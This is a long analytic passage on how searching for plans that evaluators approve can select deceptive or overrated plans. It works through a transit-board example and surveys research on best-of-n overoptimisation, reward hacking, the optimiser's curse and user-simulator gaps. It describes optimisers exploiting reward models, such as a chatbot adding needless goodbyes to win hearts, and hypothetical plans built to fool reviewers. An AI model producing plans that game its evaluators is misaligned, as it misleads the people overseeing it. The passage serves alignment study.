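The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a plan's value and the board's error in judging it are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Approval is value plus error. A planner draws plans at random and keeps the one with the highest approval.

Value and error vary equally, so on average half of a plan's approval is value. The best of 100 plans has an expected approval of about 3.5 and an expected value of about 1.8. For the best of a million, the figures are 6.9 and 3.4. Comparing ten thousand times as many plans nearly doubles the expected value.

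Now suppose that one plan in 100 million is deceptive, with an approval of 10 and a value of −100.

| Plans compared | Approval of best ordinary plan | Value of that plan | Chance that a deceptive plan wins | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1 in a million | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 10 million | 7.5 | 3.7 | 10% | −6 |
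| 100 million | 8.1 | 4.0 | 63% | −62 |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | over 99.9% | −100 |

The expected value peaks at about 3.0, when the planner compares roughly 150,000 plans. Developers who tested searches of up to 10,000 plans would see steady improvement and would almost certainly never encounter a deceptive plan. They would have no reason to expect that a search a thousand times longer would do harm on average.

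A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 per cent of plans gets an expected value of about 1.9, with a one-in-a-million risk of picking a deceptive plan, however many plans it draws. Taking the best of 100 plans carries the same risk but has a slightly lower expected value. If the quantilizer picked from only the top millionth, its risk would be 1 per cent, the same as for taking the best of a million.

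### The optimiser's curse

Even among ordinary plans, the highest-scoring plan is worth only half its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for analysts who rank projects by estimated value. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average, because error probably raised the highest one.

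In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. According to their 2007 correction to the paper, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

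Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the worked example without deceptive plans, this means halving every approval score. The board then knows what to expect from the winner, but the ranking doesn't change, so the same plan wins.

The adjustment can change the choice if the board judges some plans less reliably than others. Suppose an ordinary network has an approval of 2, and the board's errors on ordinary networks have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its expected value is 2/(1 + 0.25), or 1.6. A strange network has an approval of 4, but the board's errors on strange networks have a standard deviation of 2, so its expected value is 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8. A skeptical board would therefore choose the ordinary network, despite its lower approval.

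A board that knew about the deceptive plans could also protect itself by rejecting any plan with an approval of 10. Ordinary plans score that high about once in 1.3 trillion draws, so a plan that does is thousands of times more likely to be deceptive than ordinary. But the board would have to know roughly how deceptive plans score and how common they are.

### Measuring the amount of selection

The number of plans compared is one measure of search strength. Researchers also use the KL divergence between the distribution of plans a search selects and the distribution its source produces.

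Give each plan a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the source's plans that score below it. A single random draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n draws has rank u with probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n. The result is about 3.6 nats for 100 plans, 12.8 for a million and 19.7 for a billion.

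Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a source with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples someone draws, the distribution of selected outputs can differ from the source's distribution by at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the source is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, which is probably true of detailed transit plans.

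KL divergence is a poor guide to danger in the worked example. Going from 100 plans to a million adds 9.2 nats. Going from a million to a billion adds only 6.9, yet raises the chance of a deceptive winner from 1 per cent to near certainty. This happens because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of plans, while the chance of finding a rare plan grows in proportion to that number until the chance nears 1.

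Beirami and colleagues also give a reason to think that short searches get most of the benefit. They show that the best of n plans outscores another plan from the same source at most n/(n + 1) of the time. With 100 plans that limit is 99 per cent, so a longer search can raise that limit by at most one percentage point. A longer search can still raise the winning score, which matters if the best plans are much better than the good ones.

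### Thin tails and heavy tails

The ordinary plans in the example keep improving because very large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much the result depends on the rarity of large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Otherwise it is light-tailed, or *thin-tailed*.

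Suppose a plan has an approval of 7. If value and error are both normal, a value of 3.5 with an error of 3.5 is about 200,000 times more likely than a value of 0 with an error of 7, so high approval is good evidence of high value. Now suppose value is still normal but error is heavy-tailed, with a chance of about 1/x³ of exceeding x. About one plan in 343 then has an error above 7, but only about one in 184,000 has both a value and an error above 3.5. A plan with very high approval is then probably an ordinary plan that the board has badly misjudged.

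With normal errors, the most approved of a million plans would have an expected value of 3.4. With errors like these, it would have an approval of roughly 100 but an expected value close to zero, so the city would do about as well with a random draft. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which overstates their result. In their theorem, the search loses all its benefit, but the chosen plan is no worse on average than an unselected one.

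A stronger search can also keep finding better plans, on average, despite error. If error is independent of value and has thin enough tails, and value has no upper limit, then the expected value of the plans that pass a threshold provably rises without limit as the threshold rises. Part of the search is still wasted on selecting for error.

Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two reward models to see which kind of error real systems have. One model scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments. The other scored 30,000 such strings and 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, although those for one set of random strings were ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because they measured the scores, not the errors. A few tens of thousands of samples also provide little information about what happens once in 100 million.

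A board that rates plans from 0 to 1 can't make arbitrarily large errors, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The bounded scale prevents one absurd score from outweighing everything else, but the board can't rank plans that all get the top score.

### When bad plans are harder to judge

Thin tails aren't enough if the board's errors depend on the quality of the plan. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is normally distributed and the board judges every plan perfectly, except those with values between −1 and 1. On those, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The board is right on average about every kind of plan, and no tail is heavy. But as the threshold rises, more of the plans that pass are mediocre ones that the board overrates, because errors that large are more common than excellent plans. Kwa and colleagues state that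 the average value of the plans that pass tends to zero. It actually tends to 1, because mediocre plans with values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still holds, since the average stays below 1 however high the threshold is.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two other kinds of dependence. In the first, value and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. If value varies more than error, selecting for approval raises value without limit. The relation between approval and value is also linear, so the board can learn from ordinary plans how much value a given level of approval indicates in extraordinary ones.

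In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors tend to occur on the worst plans. Value is never negative and averages 1. With one choice of parameters, the average value is about 0.14 for plans with approval above 10 and about 0.0025 for plans with approval above 20. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, because a stronger search pushes value towards its minimum instead of back to the average. In this family, value falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. Tail weight alone doesn't determine the outcome, so developers also need to know which plans the large errors fall on.

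The deceptive plans in the worked example belong here as well. They don't make the error heavy-tailed, since errors exceed 110 only through the usual normally distributed variation. A search through ten trillion plans would find ordinary plans with approvals above 10, and the expected value would recover to about 5. The reassuring limit therefore holds, but the city would get disastrous plans across a very wide range of smaller searches before reaching it.

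### Theory on when to stop

Several recent papers study best-of-n, mostly to find when drawing more samples starts to make the selected output worse. They usually compare a model's score with true quality and don't separate the model's prediction errors from the errors of the people it predicts. If a model predicts the board exactly, the results apply to the board's own errors.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, conclude that expected quality changes direction at most once as n grows. Their theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. In the worked example, expected quality rises, collapses and then recovers, and it would still do so if the example's values were capped at some large number to make them bounded. The conclusion needs a further condition on how quality varies with score, and unless that condition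 holds, developers who find a peak can't assume it is the only one. Even when it does hold, a steady rise in tests doesn't rule out a later fall.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the *regret*, which is how far the chosen output falls short of what a better way of choosing would produce. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound is

C/N + √(Nε²).

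C measures how rarely the source produces the outputs that the better method would choose, and ε² is the average squared error of the score on the source's outputs. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a longer list is more likely to include something good, but the second term grows because the list is also more likely to include something whose score is far too high. The best N balances the two terms. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret grows like the second term, so a better proof cannot remove this growth.

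The average error can be small even when the worst errors are large. In the worked example, the board's error on a deceptive plan is 110. The squared error is 12,100, but only one plan in 100 million is deceptive, so these plans add about 0.00012 to an average squared error of 1. Developers who compared approval with value on ordinary samples would not notice this increase.

Huang and colleagues propose a different selection rule, called inference-time pessimism. It rejects outputs that score below a threshold and favors each of the rest in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Because scores have a maximum, the rule, like a quantilizer, can multiply an output's probability under the source by at most a fixed factor. For a given setting, its guarantee holds however many outputs the system samples, and with the right setting no other rule can have a substantially better guarantee.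 Even then, the guarantee gets worse as the error ε grows and as good outputs get rarer in the source.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of score are normal. Correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c, but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w. A few samples help, because correct answers usually score higher. With enough samples, the most overrated incorrect answer wins. The two are about level when

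n ≈ exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

For the transit board, this is the case where unsound networks usually score lower than sound ones but vary more, so a few score very high. Suppose the mean scores are 1 apart and the scores of sound networks have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point is at about 7 networks if the standard deviation for unsound networks is 1.5, but at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A modest error in measuring the spread could therefore lead the city to stop searching far too early or far too late.

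Yano and colleagues suggest estimating the turning point without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. This can work if incorrect answers are common enough to form a visible group, but one deceptive plan in 100 million would not show up.

### How common, how bad and how easy to reach

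None of these results determines how common deceptive plans are in a real source, and measuring this directly would mean reviewing a very large number of plans. If reviewers examine a million random plans and find no deceptive ones, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in a million. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 million with the same confidence would take 300 million plans. The reviewers would also need to recognise deceptive plans, which by assumption the board can't do.

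*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes an approach that requires less computation. It estimates how likely individual queries in a small test set are to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to a much larger number of queries. The forecast depends on whether the test set represents the extreme cases, and someone has to define the behaviour in advance. Reviewers with more time might be able to define it for plans that fool a hurried board, but nobody could do so for plans that fool every available reviewer.

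How many plans the AI should search through depends as much on how harmful deceptive plans are as on how common they are. If deceptive plans in the worked example had a value of 0 instead of −100, a search through a billion plans would leave the city no better or worse off than a random draft. If they had a value of −1,000,000, the expected value of even the best of 100 plans would fall from 1.8 to about 0.8.

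In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a highly capable agent pursuing a flawed objective in a complex environment will do very large harm. A robot that acts at random falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world to achieve it. They also prove "Goldilocks' law", which states that, under mild conditions, pursuing some flawed objective with the right limit on optimisation does better than not optimising at all.

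The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, and their extension still treats separate groups of outcomes as unrelated. Real plans resemble one another more than either assumption allows. They also study objectives that score outcomes, whereas the board approves or rejects a plan before anyone carries it out. Their argument explains why a powerful planner's mistakes could be catastrophic, but it doesn't show that the plans that fool a board would be catastrophic.

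A directed search, which uses the scores of earlier plans to decide what to try next, may find deceptive plans much sooner than random sampling. Suppose a plan consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, which makes about a billion possible plans, and only one of them is deceptive. If each choice that matches the deceptive plan raises approval a little, a planner can start with any plan, change one choice at a time and keep the changes that raise approval. It will reach the deceptive plan after rating at most 31 plans. If approval rises only when all 30 choices match, the earlier scores don't help, and the planner has to try about half a billion plans on average.

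Kwa and colleagues ran a directed search of this general kind on a reward model. Over 1,000 rounds, it found a string that scored about 2.2, while text from a language model averaged about 0.3. The language model would write that string with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸², so random sampling would almost certainly never have found it. The score was still modest, but Kwa and colleagues note that a stronger search might find higher ones.

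A directed search also finds good plans faster, so its effect depends on whether the small improvements in approval lead towards better buses or better salesmanship. The number of plans compared is a poor measure of how selective a directed search has been. In the 30-choice example, the final plan is one in a billion even though the planner rated only 31. A real board could rate 31 plans in an afternoon, so its limited patience would protect it from a long random search but not from a short, well-directed one.

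## Whether models of human judgement stay accurate on plans chosen to please them

Every real model of the board sometimes mispredicts it, and a search favours plans that benefit from those errors as well as from the board's own mistakes. A model can therefore predict the board well on ordinary plans but badly on the plans the search selects.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented a language model as a general model of human cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, they built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a dataset of people's decisions. The critique accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well, but raises doubts about treating it as a theory of how people think. Even a transit board that only needs correct predictions has reason to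 care how the model works, because a model that gets the right answers in a different way from people may differ from them in unfamiliar cases, and a search for high scores tends to find such cases.

Reward models have the narrower task of predicting which of two texts a person will prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes one trained on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, which were not in its training data, it agreed with human labellers 66.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (66.9 per cent).

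Matching a single labeller may be a low standard, though. Suppose labellers split 79 to 21 on every pair of summaries. Two random labellers would then agree about 67 per cent of the time, but a model that always sided with the majority would agree with a random labeller 79 per cent of the time. If the labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, no model could do better than about 67 per cent. So the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much error is left. This model had at least one clear fault, because it favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people chose the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the model chose it only 62.6 per cent of the time.

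Models that play a user in conversation match people less closely. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks that normally use a simulated one. They then scored how closely 31 language models matched these people, using an index from 0 to 100 that combines conversational habits, how often the service agent succeeded, and ratings of the agent. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the agent's overall performance by 18 per cent of the scale.

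A constant overrating wouldn't change which plan a search picks. If a model adds 0.18 to the score of every network, the same network still ranks first. Errors that vary between plans can change the ranking, and an average error doesn't show how much they vary.

The models in Zhou and colleagues' main results date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the team found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real and simulated users, across 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. A mixture of two simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

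### How a small error grows

In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, explained how a model that fits people's feedback well can still mislead a system that optimises for it. She gave the example of emojis. People like an answer with a few of them, so the reward model learns that emojis are good, and a system trained on its scores puts them everywhere. She thinks the same could happen with persuasion. A little may help to get a task done and earn good ratings, without the reward model ever learning that people don't want a lot of it.

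Suppose the board's approval of a network with x express routes is 10x − x², which rises until there are five routes and then falls. The developers have ratings only for networks with none, one or two express routes, which the board scored 0, 9 and 16. The straight line that best fits these ratings is 8x + 1/3, and it is within 0.7 of each of them. A planner that can include up to 20 express routes will include all 20, because the line predicts an approval of about 160, but the board would actually rate that network −200.

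A model of human judgement can also be inaccurate about features that never appear in its training data. In Dragan's example, a robot trained without any examples of lava has no evidence about whether lava is good or bad, and then encounters it on the shortest path to its goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that optimisation can produce answers that were rare or absent in a reward model's training data. Dragan also discusses human errors in the feedback itself, which are a separate problem.

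A modern language model may well have learned that no board wants 20 express routes. Dragan worries that developers have no reliable way to turn such knowledge into the target a system optimises. She asked a model directly whether it would make people merely think they were happy. It answered no when she also asked for an explanation, and yes when she asked for only a yes or no. Newer models may be more consistent. But a planner that writes its own descriptions can try many wordings, and it needs only one that gets a yes.

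### Overoptimisation against a model that stands in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly the damage grows as answers are optimised for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised answers for the proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

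The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original source, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

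The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, doubling the distance quadruples the divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the search would have to cover about 50 billion before its result was no better than a random answer. That is far outside the tested range, but it suggests that best-of-n results worsen slowly past the peak when errors are of this ordinary kind.

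Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues expected a larger answer-writing model to exploit the proxy more, but the gold score of a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of one with 1.2 billion. They tested only those two sizes, thought neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

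The main limitation is that the experiment used a gold model in place of human judges. The proxies and the gold model were built on the same family of language models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that similarities between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to people. If a proxy and the gold model shared a flaw, answers that exploited it would score well on both, and the experiment would understate how badly the proxy predicts human judgement.

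Overoptimisation also occurs in training methods that adjust a language model directly to people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4 is the judge. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

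Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale to measure how much a search can gain from a given amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the gain at the best search length. This peak gain grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well, and both forms grow very slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

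Their theory also gives a rule for how long to search. It limits the gain to about

σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A search with K well above log(pM) therefore gains nothing more and risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so the number of candidates worth comparing grows roughly in line with the number of relevant human comparisons. A transit planner that searched ten million networks would need something like ten million comparisons from the board, and saving the board that work was the reason for having a model.

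The theory understates what a model can learn because it treats the scores of different answers as unrelated. A model that has learned the board dislikes long walks to the stop can apply this to networks nobody has rated. But the slow growth also appeared in the experiments, where the proxies could generalise. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### When real people rate the results

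*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an early test with real labellers. The researchers trained several systems to write summaries that an earlier version of their reward model would score highly, optimising some more heavily than others, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but as optimisation increased, their preferences fell further and further short of the model's predictions. Eventually, people liked summaries with higher predicted scores less.

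A study at Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict when users of the company's chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had directly optimised for hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave in live tests. The researchers then trained two new versions partly to raise this score, one with a small weight on it and the other with three times as much. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Compared with a version trained without the score, the one with the small weight got 9.7 per cent more hearts (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 19 per cent), and the other got 28 per cent more (about 19 to 37 per cent).

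So modelled approval did translate into real approval, but the optimisation was mild. Training repeatedly picked the best of four replies, penalised departures from the original chatbot, and also rewarded helpfulness and safety. Even so, the more heavily optimised version began to say goodbye for no reason. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 per cent of its replies, compared with 0.72 per cent without the heart score, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The total number of hearts doesn't show whether users also gave hearts to the needless goodbyes. If they did, the model was right about them and the fault lies in using hearts as the measure; otherwise the model was wrong.

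*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes another weakness of live tests. Users change what they ask as they learn what a system does well, so a system can raise its average rating by drawing easier requests rather than giving better answers. A chatbot that led people into more affectionate conversations would receive more heart reactions without improving its reply to any given message.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared simulated and real users more directly. They trained copies of a small language model as assistants in conversation with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model after further training on what real people had typed to chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation, and the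 scores served as the reward. Afterwards, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two of the assistants side by side for at least five rounds, choosing the reply they preferred each time.

| Simulated user in training | Judges' score before training | Judges' score after training | Real people's choices, trained over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to act like a person | 68.5 | 88.5 | 50.6% |
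| Language model trained on real users' messages | 60.9 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Both assistants gained 20 points or more with their own simulated users. Real people noticed no improvement in one and a modest improvement in the other. The judges' scores alone gave no reason to expect the difference.

Testing an assistant with a simulator it hasn't trained on helps, but the simulator can still overrate the assistant. The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 72.9 with the simulator built from real messages, well below the other assistant's 82.5. But it still scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, even though people liked the two equally. This gap between simulated scores and people's ratings may be partly because the simulated conversations covered a wider range of tasks than the writing tasks in the user study.

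In this study, the judges rather than the simulated users gave the reward, so the two simulators differed only in how they behaved. The setup resembles Cho and Wu's simulated public meetings, where language models write the criticisms that a transit planner responds to. Even if such a system predicted the final vote well, unrealistic criticisms could lead it to revise the wrong parts of the transit network.

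A simulator's score on ordinary conversations is evidently a poor guide to whether it is safe to train against. UserLM-8B, which learned from real users' messages, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, while several ordinary language models scored above 70. Yet when Suh and colleagues followed UserLM-8B's design, their simulator trained on real messages produced the better assistant. The two studies don't contradict each other, because their tasks and model sizes differed.

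### Remedies for model error

The simplest remedy is to ask people again. In the express-route example, a single rating of the 20-route network would reveal the mistake. The board would need to rate only the networks the search selected, not every one it considered, so even a long search could require few ratings.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the optimisation into k equal rounds, and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, the final gold score increases by

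βd log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds helps by the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in each round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. On their account, new labels counter the fall caused by unfamiliar answers, but not the ordinary shortfall that comes from selecting on a noisy score.

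New labels also correct only the errors that people notice. The planner therefore keeps any plans that both the model and the board overrate, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared would happen with repeated repairs.

Another remedy is to have the model represent its uncertainty. Dragan recommends keeping a range of possible reward functions instead of settling on one, because evidence that people like a little of something doesn't show whether they would like a lot of it. Suppose the transit developers keep both the straight line and the curve 10x − x², since both fit the board's ratings closely. For two express routes, both predict about 16. For 20, the line predicts 160 and the curve predicts −200. A planner that scores each network by the lower prediction chooses five express routes, which is the number the board likes best.

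That works because one of the two models happens to be right. If the developers had kept two straight lines with slightly different slopes, both would have recommended 20 routes, and their agreement would have looked reassuring. Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, have this weakness when the models are trained on the same data and make the same mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also list the pessimistic selection rule of Huang and colleagues among the methods that reduce the harm. Dragan adds that uncertainty doesn't help when feedback is consistently biased.

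A penalty for moving away from the original policy seems less useful than its popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although they thought this might depend on their training settings.

### How much a more accurate model would help

Accuracy clearly helps. Gao and colleagues' larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Suh and colleagues also trained assistants with simulators of three sizes, all trained on real users' messages. On a benchmark of real users' requests, judged by language models, these assistants beat the untrained one 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 per cent of the time, from the smallest simulator to the largest. Using larger models that were only told to role-play users brought no significant improvement. More capability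 seems to help when developers use it to fit records of real people, and much less when they just tell a capable model to act like one.

It is harder to say whether a much more accurate model would be safe for a much longer search. A model could halve its average error by improving on ordinary networks while remaining just as wrong about strange ones. Its errors also depend on what the planner produces, and Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant it trains changes. Testing a model on a sample of plans cannot establish that it is exact on every plan the planner could find.

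An experiment could still show how quickly the problem shrinks. Researchers could recruit a panel of transport officials and train several models of the panel, using 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of its ratings. With each model, a planner would pick the highest-scoring network out of one, 100, 10,000 and a million. In a separate condition, it would revise its designs in response to the scores. The panel would then rate the winners, mixed with random networks, without knowing which was which and with as much time for each as before. Researchers would compare predicted and actual approval at each search strength. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and individual differences between predicted and actual approval have a standard deviation of 0.2, rating 400 winners per condition would give the average difference to within about 0.02.

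If better models kept the difference between predicted and actual human approval near zero however long the search ran, developers could mostly fix model error by collecting enough ratings. If better models only delayed the difference until a longer search, every model would have a search length beyond which it became inaccurate, and developers would need to know that length before relying on the model.

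Written plans suit this experiment because the panel can't change the planner's task the way chatbot users change their requests. For plans developed in conversation, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) offers a method. In its study, 36 people completed 239 chats with customer-service agents trained on two kinds of simulated user, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which agent was which. The software gave participants their instructions and facts gradually so that they wouldn't put everything in the first message.

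Even the larger experiment would miss rare failures, because if it found no badly overrated plans among 400 winners, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 130.

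## Whether people approve the plans that serve them

A model that predicted the transit board perfectly would still approve every plan that the board wrongly approves. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how well people recognise the plans that help them by having people choose between plans and then carry the plans out.

### Plans people choose and plans that help them

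The study had 126 participants and 300 questions, a mix of school mathematics and trivia that took several steps to look up. For each question, a language model wrote two plans, which listed steps without giving away the answer. Participants saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them more, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the two at random, showing one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer the question, with a calculator or web search to help. Balepur and colleagues collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts. They scored each plan by how accurately and quickly people solved the question with it, adjusting for the skill of the people who received it.

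Counting a tie as half a match, most people preferred the more helpful plan for 52 per cent of the mathematics questions and 55.7 per cent of the trivia questions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Most people preferred the less helpful plan in 129 of the 300 pairs. The percentages imply that most preferred the more helpful plan in about 152 pairs and that about 19 were ties. Chance alone could easily produce a split of 152 to 129.

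People didn't know which plans suited them personally, either. They did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen.

Simple features of the plans predicted some of people's preferences. People liked plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question, and in mathematics they liked plans with repetitive wording, perhaps because these looked orderly. The features accounted for 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in preference but almost none of the variation in helpfulness. Shorter plans did help with trivia, however, so preferring them was not always a mistake.

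Balepur and colleagues read all 129 mismatches. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. People preferred a plan that looked this up in one search, but the search tool sent one of them to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it got the answer. In a basketball problem, most people preferred the familiar method of adding up the season's points and then dividing by the number of games. Only 30 per cent of those who used that plan were right first time, compared with all of those who used the plan that worked game by game.

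These faults would have been hard to spot by reading the plans. When the team examined 100 failed attempts by people and by an AI agent, most of the failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. A reviewer who checked only whether each step was correct would have approved those plans.

People's preferences probably match helpfulness somewhat better than the study found. Only about seven people tried each plan, so the helpfulness scores are noisy, and even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with them. Both plans in a pair were also usually sound. People do seem able to recognise an obvious failure, since the team dropped only seven people for failing its attention checks, some of which asked them to reject a clearly incorrect plan.

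The participants' judgments were close to chance, not reliably wrong. If the transit board judged networks this way, searching ten million of them for one it would approve would give the city a roughly average network, so the search would be useless but not disastrous.

### Experts judging research plans

Expert reviewers can misjudge plans from one source more than plans from another. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied plans for research projects on language models, some written by experts and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts had already rated the AI's plans higher. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the plans to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying each one out. Reviewers who didn't know where the plans came from scored the finished projects.

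| Average score, 1 to 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI plans | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, human plans | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall, AI plans | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall, human plans | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's plans lost their lead and ended up slightly behind, although with so few projects that final gap could be due to chance. The reviewers had overrated the AI's plans more than the others, and an exact model of the reviewers would have done the same. The optimiser's curse doesn't explain the fall, because the researchers received plans at random rather than the ones with the highest ratings.

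Newer AI systems may write research plans that hold up better, but the study still shows that specialists can misjudge work in their own field.

### What training for approval does

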